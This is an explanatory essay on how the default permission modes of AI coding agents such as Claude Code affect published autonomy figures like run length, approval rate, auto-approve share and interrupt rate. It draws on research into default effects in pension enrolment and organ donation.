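# Default Settings and the Measurement of AI Agent Autonomy

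## What agent autonomy figures record, and where default settings enter

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or running commands, in pursuit of a goal. Companies that sell agents now publish figures on how long the agents run without a human, how often users approve the actions agents request, how many sessions include no approvals, and how often users interrupt. Readers take these figures as measures of autonomy, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) informally defines as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. Many readers also treat them as signs that users trust the agent, or that the agent deserves that trust.

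The figures also depend on each agent product's default setting, the option that applies when the user chooses nothing. The maker will count many approvals if the default is to ask the user before each action, and few if it is not. Few people dispute that the setting matters, but it is harder to say how much. The size of its effect determines how useful the published figures are as evidence about users and models.

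### What happens in a session

A session is one continuous piece of work with an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, describes a session as alternating between user messages and agent responses. The user types a task, such as "fix the failing login test". The agent reads files, searches the code, edits something, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops, and can include many tool calls.

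Before some of these calls, the user sees a permission prompt, which asks them to approve or reject a single action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a simple version in a system for running scientific workflows with the help of agents. The system shows the proposed action and waits for the user's answer. By default, the agent can edit files inside the user's own project without asking, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or submit a workflow.

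The permission mode determines which actions trigger a prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several modes. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's product documentation, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, another model, called the classifier, checks actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Manual mode was the built-in default until August 2026, when auto mode began to replace it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

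According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Code applies the permission mode first. In Manual mode, it then looks for allow rules, which are saved instructions that let a named kind of action run without a prompt. It asks the user only about calls that neither check has settled. The settings therefore determine how many questions a user gets, and which ones, before the user has formed an opinion about any of them.

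Two other events can stop the agent before it finishes. The agent may ask the user a question, such as which of two designs they prefer. The model decides to ask this question, whereas the product's settings trigger permission prompts. The user may also interrupt the agent while it is working. If neither happens, the agent finishes and returns control to the user.

### The four figures

Run length is the time an agent works between one stop and the next. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch declines to define autonomy and instead sorts agents by how long their turns last. Reports differ on what counts as a stop. Anthropic times each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and does not list the permission prompt among those stops. Run length also depends on whether the time a prompt sits unanswered is counted. The runtime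 measure that Baumann and colleagues use excludes time spent waiting for the user. Claude Code can record the wait at a prompt separately from the execution of the action, so an analyst with those records could calculate run length either way.

Approval rate is the share of permission prompts that users answer with yes. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code logs every decision about a tool call as "accept" or "reject", together with its source. An acceptance may come from a user who clicked yes or from "config", which means that a rule, mode or other setting decided automatically and nobody saw a prompt. Dividing all acceptances by all decisions therefore does not give an approval rate, because the totals include these automatic decisions. Claude Code also logs a rejection when a user dismisses a prompt without answering. If a user picks "yes, and don't ask again",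 it logs one acceptance and saves an allow rule. It then logs later matching calls as "config" in ordinary interactive sessions, but as further acceptances by the user in sessions that another program runs. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also marks whether a decision came from configuration or from the user.

The auto-approve share is the share of sessions run in an auto-approve mode, meaning any permission mode in which actions run without a human answering prompts. It measures which setting was on, whether or not the user ever chose it. Auto-approve modes include auto mode, where a classifier still checks actions, and Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode, which drops nearly all prompts and checks. Claude Code's configuration name for Manual mode is still "default", which could mislead people working from its logs, because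 Manual mode is no longer the default for most sessions.

Interrupt rate is the share of turns in which the user stops the agent while it is working. Users who read each command before it runs can object at the prompt instead of interrupting. Anthropic makes the same observation about new users, who approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy by inspecting the orchestration code used to run an agent, without observing the agent at work. This avoids the problem of user behaviour, but the resulting score provides no information about how people use the agent.

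### One user, one task, two modes

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to change the date format throughout a small web application and then push the result to a shared repository. She has used the agent for months and knows roughly what it gets wrong. The job takes 24 minutes of agent work. Apart from reading and searching, the agent makes six file edits and runs ten shell commands that would trigger a prompt in Manual mode. The last command is the push, which her own rule makes subject to a prompt in both modes. The only thing she dislikes is the agent's attempt to run the entire test suite when only the date tests matter.

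In Manual mode she gets sixteen prompts. She answers yes to fifteen and no to one, and the agent runs the smaller set of tests. She doesn't interrupt the agent because she doesn't need to.

In auto mode, fifteen of the sixteen actions run without the agent asking for approval, including the full test suite, which is wasteful but harmless. The user is watching, and when she sees the suite start at minute 15, she interrupts and tells the agent to run only the date tests. The agent then works for another nine minutes, during which it asks to push and she agrees.

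| Figure | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average run length, if a permission prompt counts as a stop | 1.4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Average run length, if only finishing, questions and interruptions count | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Approval rate | 15 of 16 (94%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Auto-approve share | 0 of 1 session | 1 of 1 session |
| Interrupt rate | 0 of 1 turn | 1 of 2 turns |

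(Both run lengths leave out the time the agent spends waiting for her. If she takes half a minute over each prompt and the clock keeps running, the single turn in Manual mode lasts 32 minutes.)

Percentages from a single session mean little, but the same mechanism operates across a million sessions. The programmer trusted the agent equally in both cases and objected to the same command. The model was equally reliable and made the same misjudgement. All four figures still changed. Auto mode makes runs nearly six times longer under one definition of a stop and half as long under the other, so the direction of a default's effect on run length depends on what counts as the end of a run.

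The example assumes that the agent's own behavior stays the same when the setting changes, which may not be true of real products. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Changing the mode can therefore remove questions as well as permission prompts, so a drop in questions after the change would not show that the model had become more confident.

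### Four candidate causes

Anthropic describes the autonomy agents exercise in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Splitting the product's part in two gives four possible causes of any observed figure.

Default settings enter autonomy figures most directly through the setting an agent ships with. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can deliberately choose the level of autonomy at which an agent operates, even when its capabilities and environment are held fixed. A developer who changes the default makes that choice for every user who doesn't choose a setting themselves.

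Friction is the time, effort and attention needed to change a setting or answer a prompt. A user may stay in the default mode because she never finds out that the one she would prefer exists, or may click yes because she doesn't have time to read the command. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. Friction also need not be equal in both directions. In Manual mode, Claude Code can add an option to the prompt for a shell command that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Users can therefore discover auto mode from the prompts in Manual mode, whereas users in auto mode see few prompts of any kind.

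Many readers hope the figures will show the user's trust, meaning her expectation that things will turn out well if she lets the agent act unchecked. The agent's reliability, meaning how often its actions are correct and wanted, is separate, since people can trust a poor agent or distrust a good one. Reliability also affects the figures. A more reliable agent should draw fewer refusals and interruptions, but if it is also faster, its runs will be shorter.

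The four are connected. A user may keep the default because she has considered it and agrees with it. A maker may loosen the default because its models have become more reliable, in which case a jump in the auto-approve share does give some information about reliability. But that information reflects the maker's judgement of the agent, and readers of the figure will usually mistake it for the users' judgement.

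### Why more data does not remove the problem

A confound is a factor that moves a measured figure and is mistaken for the cause under study. Default settings fit this definition, and their effect, unlike that of random error, does not shrink as the sample grows. Some users will press the wrong key, refuse a command they meant to allow, or forget which mode they are in, but these errors fall in both directions and tend to cancel in a large sample. If 600 of 1,000 users never change the permission mode, all 600 add to the count of manual sessions when the product ships in Manual mode, and to the count of auto sessions when it ships in auto mode. With ten million users in the same proportions, six million would still be in the mode the maker chose, so the larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

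An autonomy figure alone does not show whether a user chose auto mode after weighing the risks or had it on by default. Even a log entry that records the approval policy in force does not by itself show whether anyone chose it.

This matters because people draw practical conclusions from the figures. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang" from its own usage data, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and it advises against rules that would require a human to approve every action. Baumann and colleagues, who look at how much code agents write and how seldom they ask for guidance, conclude that autonomy is outpacing oversight. A high approval rate has at least three possible explanations: the agent proposes sensible actions, users have come to trust it, or users have stopped reading what they approve. Anthropic relies on the last of these in its case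 for making auto mode the default. If default settings account for much of the figures, each of these arguments needs correcting by a different amount.

Approval rates are also harder to compare between products, because products request approval for different actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Codex approves operations by itself inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent may act freely, and interrupts the user only when an action would cross the boundary. A product that prompts the user about every file edit collects many easy approvals that Codex never requests. Codex might therefore have a lower approval rate only because its prompts involve harder decisions.

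The evidence has to show how much each of the four figures would have differed if the maker had shipped a different default setting, with the same users, tasks and model. The clearest evidence would come from a maker that randomly assigned new users to different starting modes and published all four figures for each group. Without such an experiment, one can look at how the figures change when a maker changes a default, how many users ever switch away from the default they were given, and what research in other fields has found over decades of measuring the effect of defaults.

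## Theory: how a setting changes run length, approval rate and the share of users on auto-approve

Without an experiment, arithmetic can still show how a default setting affects run length, approval rate and the share of users on auto-approve, and sometimes whether each rises or falls. Invented numbers are enough for this because the question is how these quantities depend on one another, though real products will have different numbers.

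### Run length

The stop rate is the number of stops per hour of agent work, from all causes together. Average run length is its inverse: an agent that works for an hour and stops 30 times has worked for two minutes at a stretch. If permission prompts, questions from the agent, user interruptions and completed tasks each occur at a constant rate, the rates simply add up:

*mean run length = 1 / (prompts + questions + interruptions + completions per hour)*

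Suppose that in one hour of work under manual approval an agent triggers 24 prompts, asks 2 questions and completes 3 tasks, and that the user interrupts it once. The agent stops 30 times in that hour, so its average run lasts 2 minutes. Without the prompts, it would stop 6 times and its average run would last 10 minutes, five times as long with the same model and the same user.

The setting also affects how visible an improvement in the model is. If a better model asks one question an hour instead of two, average run length rises by about four seconds under manual approval and by two minutes without approval prompts.

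The effect is far larger among the longest runs, and both Anthropic and jellyfishresearch focus on the longest 0.1% of turns. Without prompts, about one run in 20 would last more than half an hour at the constant rates above, compared with about one in three million with prompts.

All of this treats a prompt as the end of a run. Suppose instead that the clock keeps running while the prompt waits for an answer, and that each answer takes 30 seconds. Ten minutes of agent work contain four prompts, which add two minutes of waiting, so manual approval now gives 12-minute runs against 10 without prompts. The formula becomes:

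*mean run length = (1 + prompts per hour × hours of waiting per prompt) / (questions + interruptions + completions per hour)*

The bias is now in the opposite direction, and it grows as users take longer to notice prompts. If they take five minutes on average, the average run under manual approval lasts 30 minutes, and the agent is idle for 20 of them. An analyst could also pause the clock at each prompt until the user answers, which removes the direct effect of the default.

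| What the clock does at a prompt | Manual approval | No prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, and a new run begins after the answer | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Keeps running through the wait | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Pauses, then resumes the same run | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Anthropic does not count prompts as stops, and it does not specify in its post which of the other two rows applies. jellyfishresearch reports "wall minutes", which include gaps when the agent was inactive. One agent in its sample ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process.

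Stops do not arrive at constant rates. If they did, the longest 0.1% of runs would start at about ten times the median. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasts around 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile reached more than 45 minutes, a ratio of about sixty. Quick questions and long rewrites evidently have different stop rates. This variation affects percentiles, so the one-in-three-million figure should not be taken literally. It has less effect on the average, which equals total agent time divided by total stops however the stops are distributed.

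A more serious problem is that removing the prompts may change the other rates. If the user was refusing one action an hour at the prompt, she may now interrupt the agent instead. The agent then stops 7 times an hour, and the average run lasts 8.6 minutes. If the new mode also discourages the agent from asking questions, as Claude Code's auto mode does, and it asks one fewer an hour, the average returns to 10 minutes. It would then look as if nothing else had changed, although the user was interrupting twice as often.

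*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) gives one published figure for how a setting changes the stop rate. It reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, "stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones". If that means stops per hour of work, average runs are two-thirds longer. In the example above, the sandbox would have to remove half of the 24 prompts to have this effect.

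The 40% figure is Cursor's own, and Haugland does not explain how it was measured. Only a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox, so some of the difference may come from who used it and for what. Cursor also rewrote the agent's tool descriptions and began telling the agent which restriction had caused a command to fail, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing approval prompts.

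### Approval rate

The approval rate is an average over the prompts a user sees, so it changes when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose 100 actions trigger prompts under manual approval. Ninety are routine, such as editing a project file, and the user approves 99% of them. The other ten are risky, such as deleting a directory, and she approves 70% of them. On average, she approves 89.1 routine actions and 7 risky ones, an approval rate of 96.1%.

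Now the maker ships a sandbox that lets 80 of the routine actions run without a prompt. The user sees 20 prompts, half of them for risky actions, and approves 16.9 on average, or 84.5%, even though she would answer each prompt the same way as before.

The filter caused this fall, not a loss of trust, and the fall could hide a rise in trust. If the user had grown more trusting and approved 80% of risky actions, the rate would be 89.5%, still well below where it started. A different filter would raise the rate. If the product blocked eight of the ten risky actions and asked about everything else, the user would approve 98.4% of the prompts.

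Users also filter their own prompts through allow rules. They mostly save rules for the kinds of action they always approve, so with each new rule, a larger share of the remaining prompts are for actions they might reject. Approval rates could therefore fall as users gain experience, even if they come to trust the agent more.

Reporting the approval rate separately for each kind of action would help, since the 99% and 70% rates in the example did not change. It would only partly solve the problem, because a sandbox also changes which actions of each kind trigger prompts. Harmless shell commands run without a prompt, so those that still trigger one are riskier than shell commands in general. Another option is to count refusals per 100 attempted actions. This count changes less, from 3.9 to 3.1, when the sandbox is added, but it falls to zero in a mode without prompts, whatever the user thinks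 of the agent.

The example also assumes that the number of prompts has no effect on how carefully people read them. Haugland claims that users inspect approvals less carefully as they pile up. Suppose the user skims and approves 70% of the risky actions when she sees 100 prompts, but reads more closely and approves 60% when she sees 20. The overall approval rate then falls from 96.1% to 79.5%. The change in the mix of prompts accounts for 11.6 points of this and closer reading for 5, but an analyst who saw only the overall rate could not separate the two.

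### The auto-approve share

A simple model of the share of users on auto-approve divides users into three groups. Some choose auto-approve whatever the default is, some always choose manual approval, and the rest keep the default, whether through inattention, the effort of changing it or some other cause. Only the first group is on auto-approve when manual approval is the default, and the third group joins them when auto-approve is the default.

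Suppose 25% of users are on auto when the product ships in manual, and 85% when it ships in auto. Then 25% want auto, 15% want manual and 60% follow the default. The default effect, meaning the increase in an option's share of users when it is the default, is 60 percentage points.

The followers may have preferences too, but their behaviour does not reveal them. From the two observations together, we can conclude only that the share of all users who want auto is between 25% (if no followers want it) and 85% (if all of them do). Nothing in the model narrows that range further.

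An analyst with data from only one default can infer even less. With only the manual default, the analyst knows that 25% of users chose auto, but cannot tell how many of the other 75% decided against it and how many never looked at the setting. The share who want auto could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. With only the auto default, the range is 0% to 85%.

Most published data are one-sided in this way. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, and that the share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Claude Code shipped in manual throughout. If sessions stand in roughly for users, these figures give a minimum for how many wanted auto, but no maximum. The rise may mean that users came to want auto, or that they wanted it from the beginning and took a while to change the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may come from users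 configuring the product to match their preferences.

### What the consistent choosers show

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. This fails when the default affects the choice, because changing the default would make the same population seem to prefer auto one month and manual the next. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out how much can still be inferred about preferences in such cases. A later version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020.

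Their solution is to trust choices only when they come from consistent choosers, meaning people who would pick the same option under either default. Analysts usually see each person under one default only, so they cannot list who these people are. They can still count them. Someone who switches to auto when the default is manual has gone against the default, and would presumably also be on auto if the product had shipped that way. The same reasoning applies to someone who switches to manual when the default is auto. Goldin and Reck therefore use the people who go against each default to measure the two kinds of consistent chooser:

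*share of consistent choosers who want auto = A / (A + M)*

Here A is the share of users on auto under the manual default, and M is the share on manual under the auto default. In the example, A is 25% and M is 15%, so 40% of users are consistent, and 62.5% of those want auto. Averaging the shares on auto under the two defaults (25% and 85%) would instead give 55%, because it counts half of the followers as wanting auto. This pulls the estimate towards an even split.

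Goldin and Reck apply the formula to a US workplace pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% took part, and when the employer enrolled them unless they opted out, 85.9% did. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted to be in the plan.

### Four assumptions behind the 62.5%

The estimate holds only if the default does not change what people want. Goldin and Reck find it unlikely that employees read the default as advice from their employer, partly because employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the default rate. The assumption is less plausible for agents. The maker of an agent knows how often its classifier makes mistakes and most users do not, so users could reasonably treat an auto default as a sign that auto is safe. If they do, some of the 60% are changing their minds, and the 85% on auto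 is closer to what people want once they know the maker's view.

The users observed under each default must also be alike. Random assignment would make them alike on average. The pension study compares people hired before and after the firm changed its policy in April 1998, and finds that the two groups had similar characteristics. The users of an agent product can change much faster. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so if a default changed in that period, the users just before and just after the change could have been quite different.

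Consistent choosers must also want what they consistently choose. This assumption can fail if, for example, an employer locks the setting, so that it stays the same whatever the default is and whatever the user wants. Haugland mentions that Cursor's sandbox takes its rules partly from administrators' settings. If employers had imposed manual approval on a third of the users who never leave it, only 10% of users would have chosen manual for themselves, and 71% of those who made a consistent choice of their own would want auto.

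The pension data offer some support for this assumption. Employees could keep their employer's contributions only after two years, so those who expected to leave sooner had less reason to join the plan. Goldin and Reck find that the groups with the highest estimated preference for joining were also the most likely to still be at the firm two years later. An analyst of agent data could run a similar check, such as whether the groups that seem to want auto have long tasks and few risky commands.

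Finally, the formula assumes that nobody defies the default by choosing auto when the product ships in manual and manual when it ships in auto. Such people may well exist among programmers, some of whom change shipped settings on principle or suspect that an auto default serves the maker. The formula counts them as consistent choosers, adding equal numbers to those who appear to prefer auto and those who appear to prefer manual, which pulls the estimate towards 50%.

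Suppose 5% of users are defiers, who choose the opposite of whichever default they get. Then 20% of users choose auto under both defaults and 10% choose manual under both, so 66.7% of consistent choosers want auto. If 15% are defiers, the most possible given these data, all consistent choosers want auto. So if there are any defiers, 62.5% is a minimum for the consistent group.

Defiers widen the range for all users more. If 5% of users are defiers, the share wanting auto could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. If the number of defiers is unknown, the range is 10% to 100%, so observing users under two different defaults rules out only shares below 10%. In the pension data, dropping the assumption that there are no defiers widens the range from 49–86% to 35–100%.

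Goldin and Reck point out a partial check. If making auto the default reduced its use in any subgroup, that subgroup must contain defiers. They found no such subgroup among the employees, but the check can miss defiers if followers outnumber them in their subgroup. A company with logs of the same people under both defaults could look for defiers directly, though someone whose choice moved away from the new default might have had a bad experience in between.

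### From consistent choosers to everyone

Even if all four assumptions hold, the 62.5% describes only the consistent users, who are 40% of the total. It applies to everyone only if following the default is unrelated to what people want. Goldin and Reck think this will often be false, and give two accounts of why people follow defaults. Some people may be passive by disposition, and passive people may or may not want different things from everyone else. Or people may switch only when it is worth the trouble, in which case the consistent users are mostly those with strong preferences.

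The second account fits permission modes well. A programmer who runs agents all day gains a lot from auto and will find the setting, while someone who uses an agent twice a week might mildly prefer auto but never bother to switch.

The formula also errs when switching is easier in one direction than the other. Suppose half of users want auto and half want manual. Under a manual default, half of those who want auto switch to it, because the prompts offer the option. Under an auto default, only 30% of those who want manual switch to it. Then 25% of all users are consistently on auto and 15% consistently on manual, as in the running example. The formula again gives 62.5%, although the true share who want auto is 50%.

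One remedy is to estimate preferences separately for different kinds of user. Let half the users be new and half experienced:

| | On auto, manual default | On auto, auto default | Consistent choosers who want auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Experienced users | 40% | 80% | 66.7% |
| All users | 25% | 85% | 62.5% |

If followers want the same things as consistent choosers with the same level of experience, the share of all users who want auto is the average of 50% and 66.7%, or 58.3%. The overall figure of 62.5% was too high because it gave more weight to experienced users, who are more often consistent. Goldin and Reck adjust for pay, age, sex and race in the same way, which lowers their estimate for all employees from 77.7% to 75%. When they instead assume that people opt out only if the stakes are high enough, the estimate is 69%. These estimates are fairly close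 because most of the employees were consistent. With 60% followers, they could differ much more.

Another approach is to make switching easier for a random group of users and measure how their choices change. Suppose a clear one-click choice in the settings, with no recommendation attached, raises the auto share from 25% to 40% under the manual default and lowers it from 85% to 75% under the auto default. Consistent choosers then rise from 40% to 65% of users. Of the 25 points added, 15 chose auto, so 60% of these former followers want it. The possible share of all users who want auto narrows from 25–85% to 40–75%. This works only if the new control makes it easier for people to act on their preferences without changing those preferences, so a button labelled "recommended" would invalidate the estimate.

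The most direct way to test such estimates is to compare them with the choices of people who had to pick an option with no default, a design known as active choice. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, ran this test on data from an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, who asked about 600 people whether they intended to get a COVID-19 vaccination. The share who declined was 34.2% when the default was no appointment and 30.3% when the default was an appointment. From these two numbers, the Goldin–Reck formula, if extended to everyone, predicts that 31.5% would decline under active choice, but 33.5% did.

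The formula's two-point error was about half of the 3.9-point gap between the two defaults. The formula also gave the wrong result for which default was better for the people whose answers depended on it. Judging by the active-choice figure, about 82% of those people preferred not to be vaccinated, compared with 31.5% of the consistent choosers, so the assumption that followers resemble everyone else would fail badly. But the evidence for this is thin. Each group had about 200 people, so the 3.9-point gap amounts to roughly eight people, and chance alone could produce it.

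Benkert and colleagues propose using response times instead. People who are nearly indifferent tend to answer slowly, so response times under each default help to locate the point where preferences switch. Their prediction was 33.8%, and it came closest to the active-choice figure in 57% of the samples they redrew from the data, compared with 22.5% for Goldin and Reck's formula. The method would be hard to apply to permission modes, because a user who never opens the settings makes no decision to time. The maker would first have to show her the choice, and could then just as well ask without a default.

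## Field evidence on defaults: pensions and organ donation

Economists and psychologists have measured default effects for more than two decades, mostly outside software. The best-known results come from workplace pensions and organ donation. In both fields, later work suggests that defaults have less effect on how much money is saved or how many organs are donated than the early studies implied. How far these findings apply to AI agents depends partly on why people stay with defaults.

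### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it (ease). People may read it as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement). They may also feel that they already have the default option, so switching means giving something up (endowment).

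In an agent product, ease covers finding the setting, understanding what each mode does and, in some companies, asking an administrator to unlock it. Endorsement is the user's inference that the maker knows how often its classifier errs and wouldn't ship a dangerous mode. Endowment makes switching feel like a loss. A user who has worked in Manual mode for months would feel she was giving up the safeguard of checking each command, while one who started in auto mode would feel she was giving up uninterrupted work.

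Pension researchers also emphasize inattention and procrastination. An inattentive user has never noticed the setting, while a procrastinator means to change it but keeps putting it off because the effort comes now and the benefit comes later. Economists call this tendency to give extra weight to the present "present bias".

A usage log would look much the same in all these cases, since the user stays in the default mode. But each kind of user would respond to a different change in the product. A keyboard shortcut would help someone who finds the settings menu tedious, but not someone who doesn't know that modes exist, who would benefit from a neutral notice naming the current mode. Requiring users to choose a mode before their first session would address procrastination. If endorsement keeps some users on the default, publishing the classifier's error rate should change some of their choices.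 If endowment does, existing users should react differently from new users to the same new default.

### Enrolment in a US pension plan

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a 401(k) plan at a large health care and insurance company. A 401(k) is a US workplace pension into which employees pay part of their salary. Before April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone the plan's record keeper, then choose a contribution rate and investments. From 1 April, the company enrolled all new employees unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund. They could change the rate or the investments at any time. Goldin and Reck took their pension figures from the same episode.

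Madrian and Shea compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, each group when its members had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. The plan covered 37% of the earlier group and 86% of the later group, a default effect of 49 percentage points.

The measured effect depends on whether the two groups are compared at the same length of service. By mid-1999 the earlier recruits had been at the company for another year and about 49% of them had joined, which is close to the starting figure that Goldin and Reck use. Comparing the two groups on the same day would have given an effect of 37 points. Comparing new agent users under a new default with older users under the old one has the same problem.

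The company had also stopped making new employees wait a year before they could join the plan, which might have raised participation by itself. Among employees who had not been automatically enrolled, Madrian and Shea compared those who had waited the full year with those who had not. After 15 to 27 months, 48.7% of the first group and 49.4% of the second were in the plan, so the waiting period seems to have made almost no difference.

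The default also affected people who would have joined anyway. Of the automatically enrolled employees who stayed in the plan, 76% contributed exactly 3% of pay, a rate that only around 10% of other participants chose. Most of those at 3% would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea calculate that this group and those who would have picked 3% anyway would make up only 52.9% of all new employees, while the actual share at 3% was 65.1%. The other 12% or so of new employees would have picked a different rate, presumably a higher one in most cases, since three-quarters of the participants who had signed up for themselves contributed 6% or more. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%.

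Something similar could happen in agent products with more than two modes. If auto mode is the default, some people who would have stayed in Manual mode will use it, and so will some who would have chosen bypassPermissions, which drops nearly all checks. Auto mode and bypassPermissions both count as auto-approve, so the auto-approve share would rise because of the first group but would not reflect the increase in checking for the second.

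Automatic enrolment also narrowed the differences in participation between pay groups. Participation rates across these groups ranged from 13% to 68% before the change and from 80% to 95% after it. An analyst who looked only at the later data might conclude that low-paid and high-paid employees had similar preferences.

Madrian and Shea attribute the results partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that advice mattered much, but their evidence is about how much employees contributed, while Madrian and Shea's is about which fund they invested in. Employees could well trust the company's choice of fund and ignore its choice of contribution rate, so it remains unclear how much of the 49 points comes from taking the default as advice.

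### How slowly people leave

Employees who have to sign up for themselves keep joining for years, so the default effect shrinks with time. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, much of the rise in participation among these employees took place over the first ten years of employment. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) review 25 years of their own research in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. They report that at other large employers automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months, and by 31 to 34 points after three years.

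Many of the late joiners seem to have wanted to join from the start. One employer first used active choice, requiring new employees to state a contribution rate by a deadline, and then switched to an ordinary sign-up system. After three months, participation was 28 percentage points higher under active choice. Under the sign-up system, it took two and a half years of employment to reach the same level. In a survey at another large employer, 68% of employees thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did.

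In the same way, procrastination alone could produce the rise in auto-approval with experience that Anthropic reports, even if no user's opinion of the agent changed.

The effort of choosing also affects participation. Beshears and colleagues describe a simplified form that still required employees to tick a box to join, but spared them from working out a contribution rate and investment mix because the employer had already filled these in. Within three months, the form raised participation among people outside the plan by 10 to 20 percentage points at two employers.

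*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2019) models employees who change their contribution rate only when the gain exceeds a fixed cost. A cost of about $250 per change best reproduces the behaviour in 34 US plans. Earlier studies estimated $1,000 to $2,000 or more, because employees who don't join give up valuable tax advantages and employer contributions, and only a high cost could explain that choice. Choukhmane found that the median employee who had to sign up caught up within three years with the total contributions of the median employee who was enrolled automatically. If people can make up for a late start, they lose less by waiting, so a smaller cost is enough to explain the delay.

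The $250 includes the trouble of making the change, the effort of paying attention and the effort of finding the best option. Choukhmane has evidence against some rival explanations. When companies raised the default from one positive rate to a higher one, more people left the plan altogether. A switching cost explains this. Someone who would rather save nothing may put up with 3%, but at 6% opting out becomes worth the trouble, and she then goes straight to zero. Loss aversion and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, both predict that participation would rise with the default. Beshears and colleagues saw no fall in participation at one company that moved from 3% to 6%, but Choukhmane's data cover 86 firms. By the same logic, an agent maker that shipped bypassPermissions as its default would probably drive more people back to Manual mode than one that shipped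 auto mode.

A randomised trial by Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani in Afghanistan, which avoids comparing people who joined a company in different years, also found large effects of automatic enrolment. According to Choukhmane, the trial supports two explanations, the mental effort of choosing and present bias, but did not directly test loss aversion or anchoring. The endowment explanation therefore remains largely untested in pensions.

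### From enrolment to savings

The purpose of raising participation is to raise saving. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much more people save, using nine natural experiments in which a company changed its policy for new employees only. It compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after a change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income in the long run. This figure assumes that people who leave move to a company with the same kind of plan and behave there as they did before.

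For the four companies that introduced automatic enrolment alone, Beshears and colleagues show how the estimate falls as the calculation takes in more of what happens later:

| What the estimate includes | Increase in saving (percentage points of income) |
|---|---|
| First year at the company only | 2.2 |
| First five years | 1.8 |
| Also employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Also money withdrawn on leaving | 0.6 |

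The fall from 2.2 to 1.8 comes from employees under the old system catching up, and agent users could catch up in the same way. The other 1.2 points of the 1.6-point fall have no obvious counterpart in a permission mode. They arise because employees in many plans lose some of the employer's contributions if they leave within a few years, and because people who changed jobs cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Default effects in agent products therefore need not shrink by three-quarters. Even for pensions, readers disagree about how much the remaining effect matters. In the blog post *The Edlin factor strikes again*, one correspondent thinks that getting the effect wrong by a factor of four matters a good deal, while the post's author finds what is left "still impressive".

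Choi and colleagues also studied automatic escalation, a default under which an employee's contribution rate goes up each year unless she objects. Earlier research had reported that about 85% of employees accepted it. In the main study, five companies had this default, and only 40% of their employees who were still employed on the first escalation date had their rate go up. In a larger set of 21 plans, acceptance was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

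The main reason to distrust the 85% is that the earlier researchers mostly had data that ended before the first increase was due, so they counted everyone who had not yet objected as accepting. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, acceptance is around 60%, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the employees they studied may have been more aware of each escalation date. An agent's maker could make the same mistake by counting users in auto mode the day after changing the default, because some of them will leave auto mode when the agent first does something they would have refused.

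### Registering as an organ donor

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment that is still the standard illustration of default effects. Participants imagined moving to a new state and said whether they would be organ donors there. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when they had to choose without a default (summarised in White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021, *The Limits of Defaults*). Changing the answer took one mouse click, so physical effort can hardly explain the 40-point gap between the two defaults.

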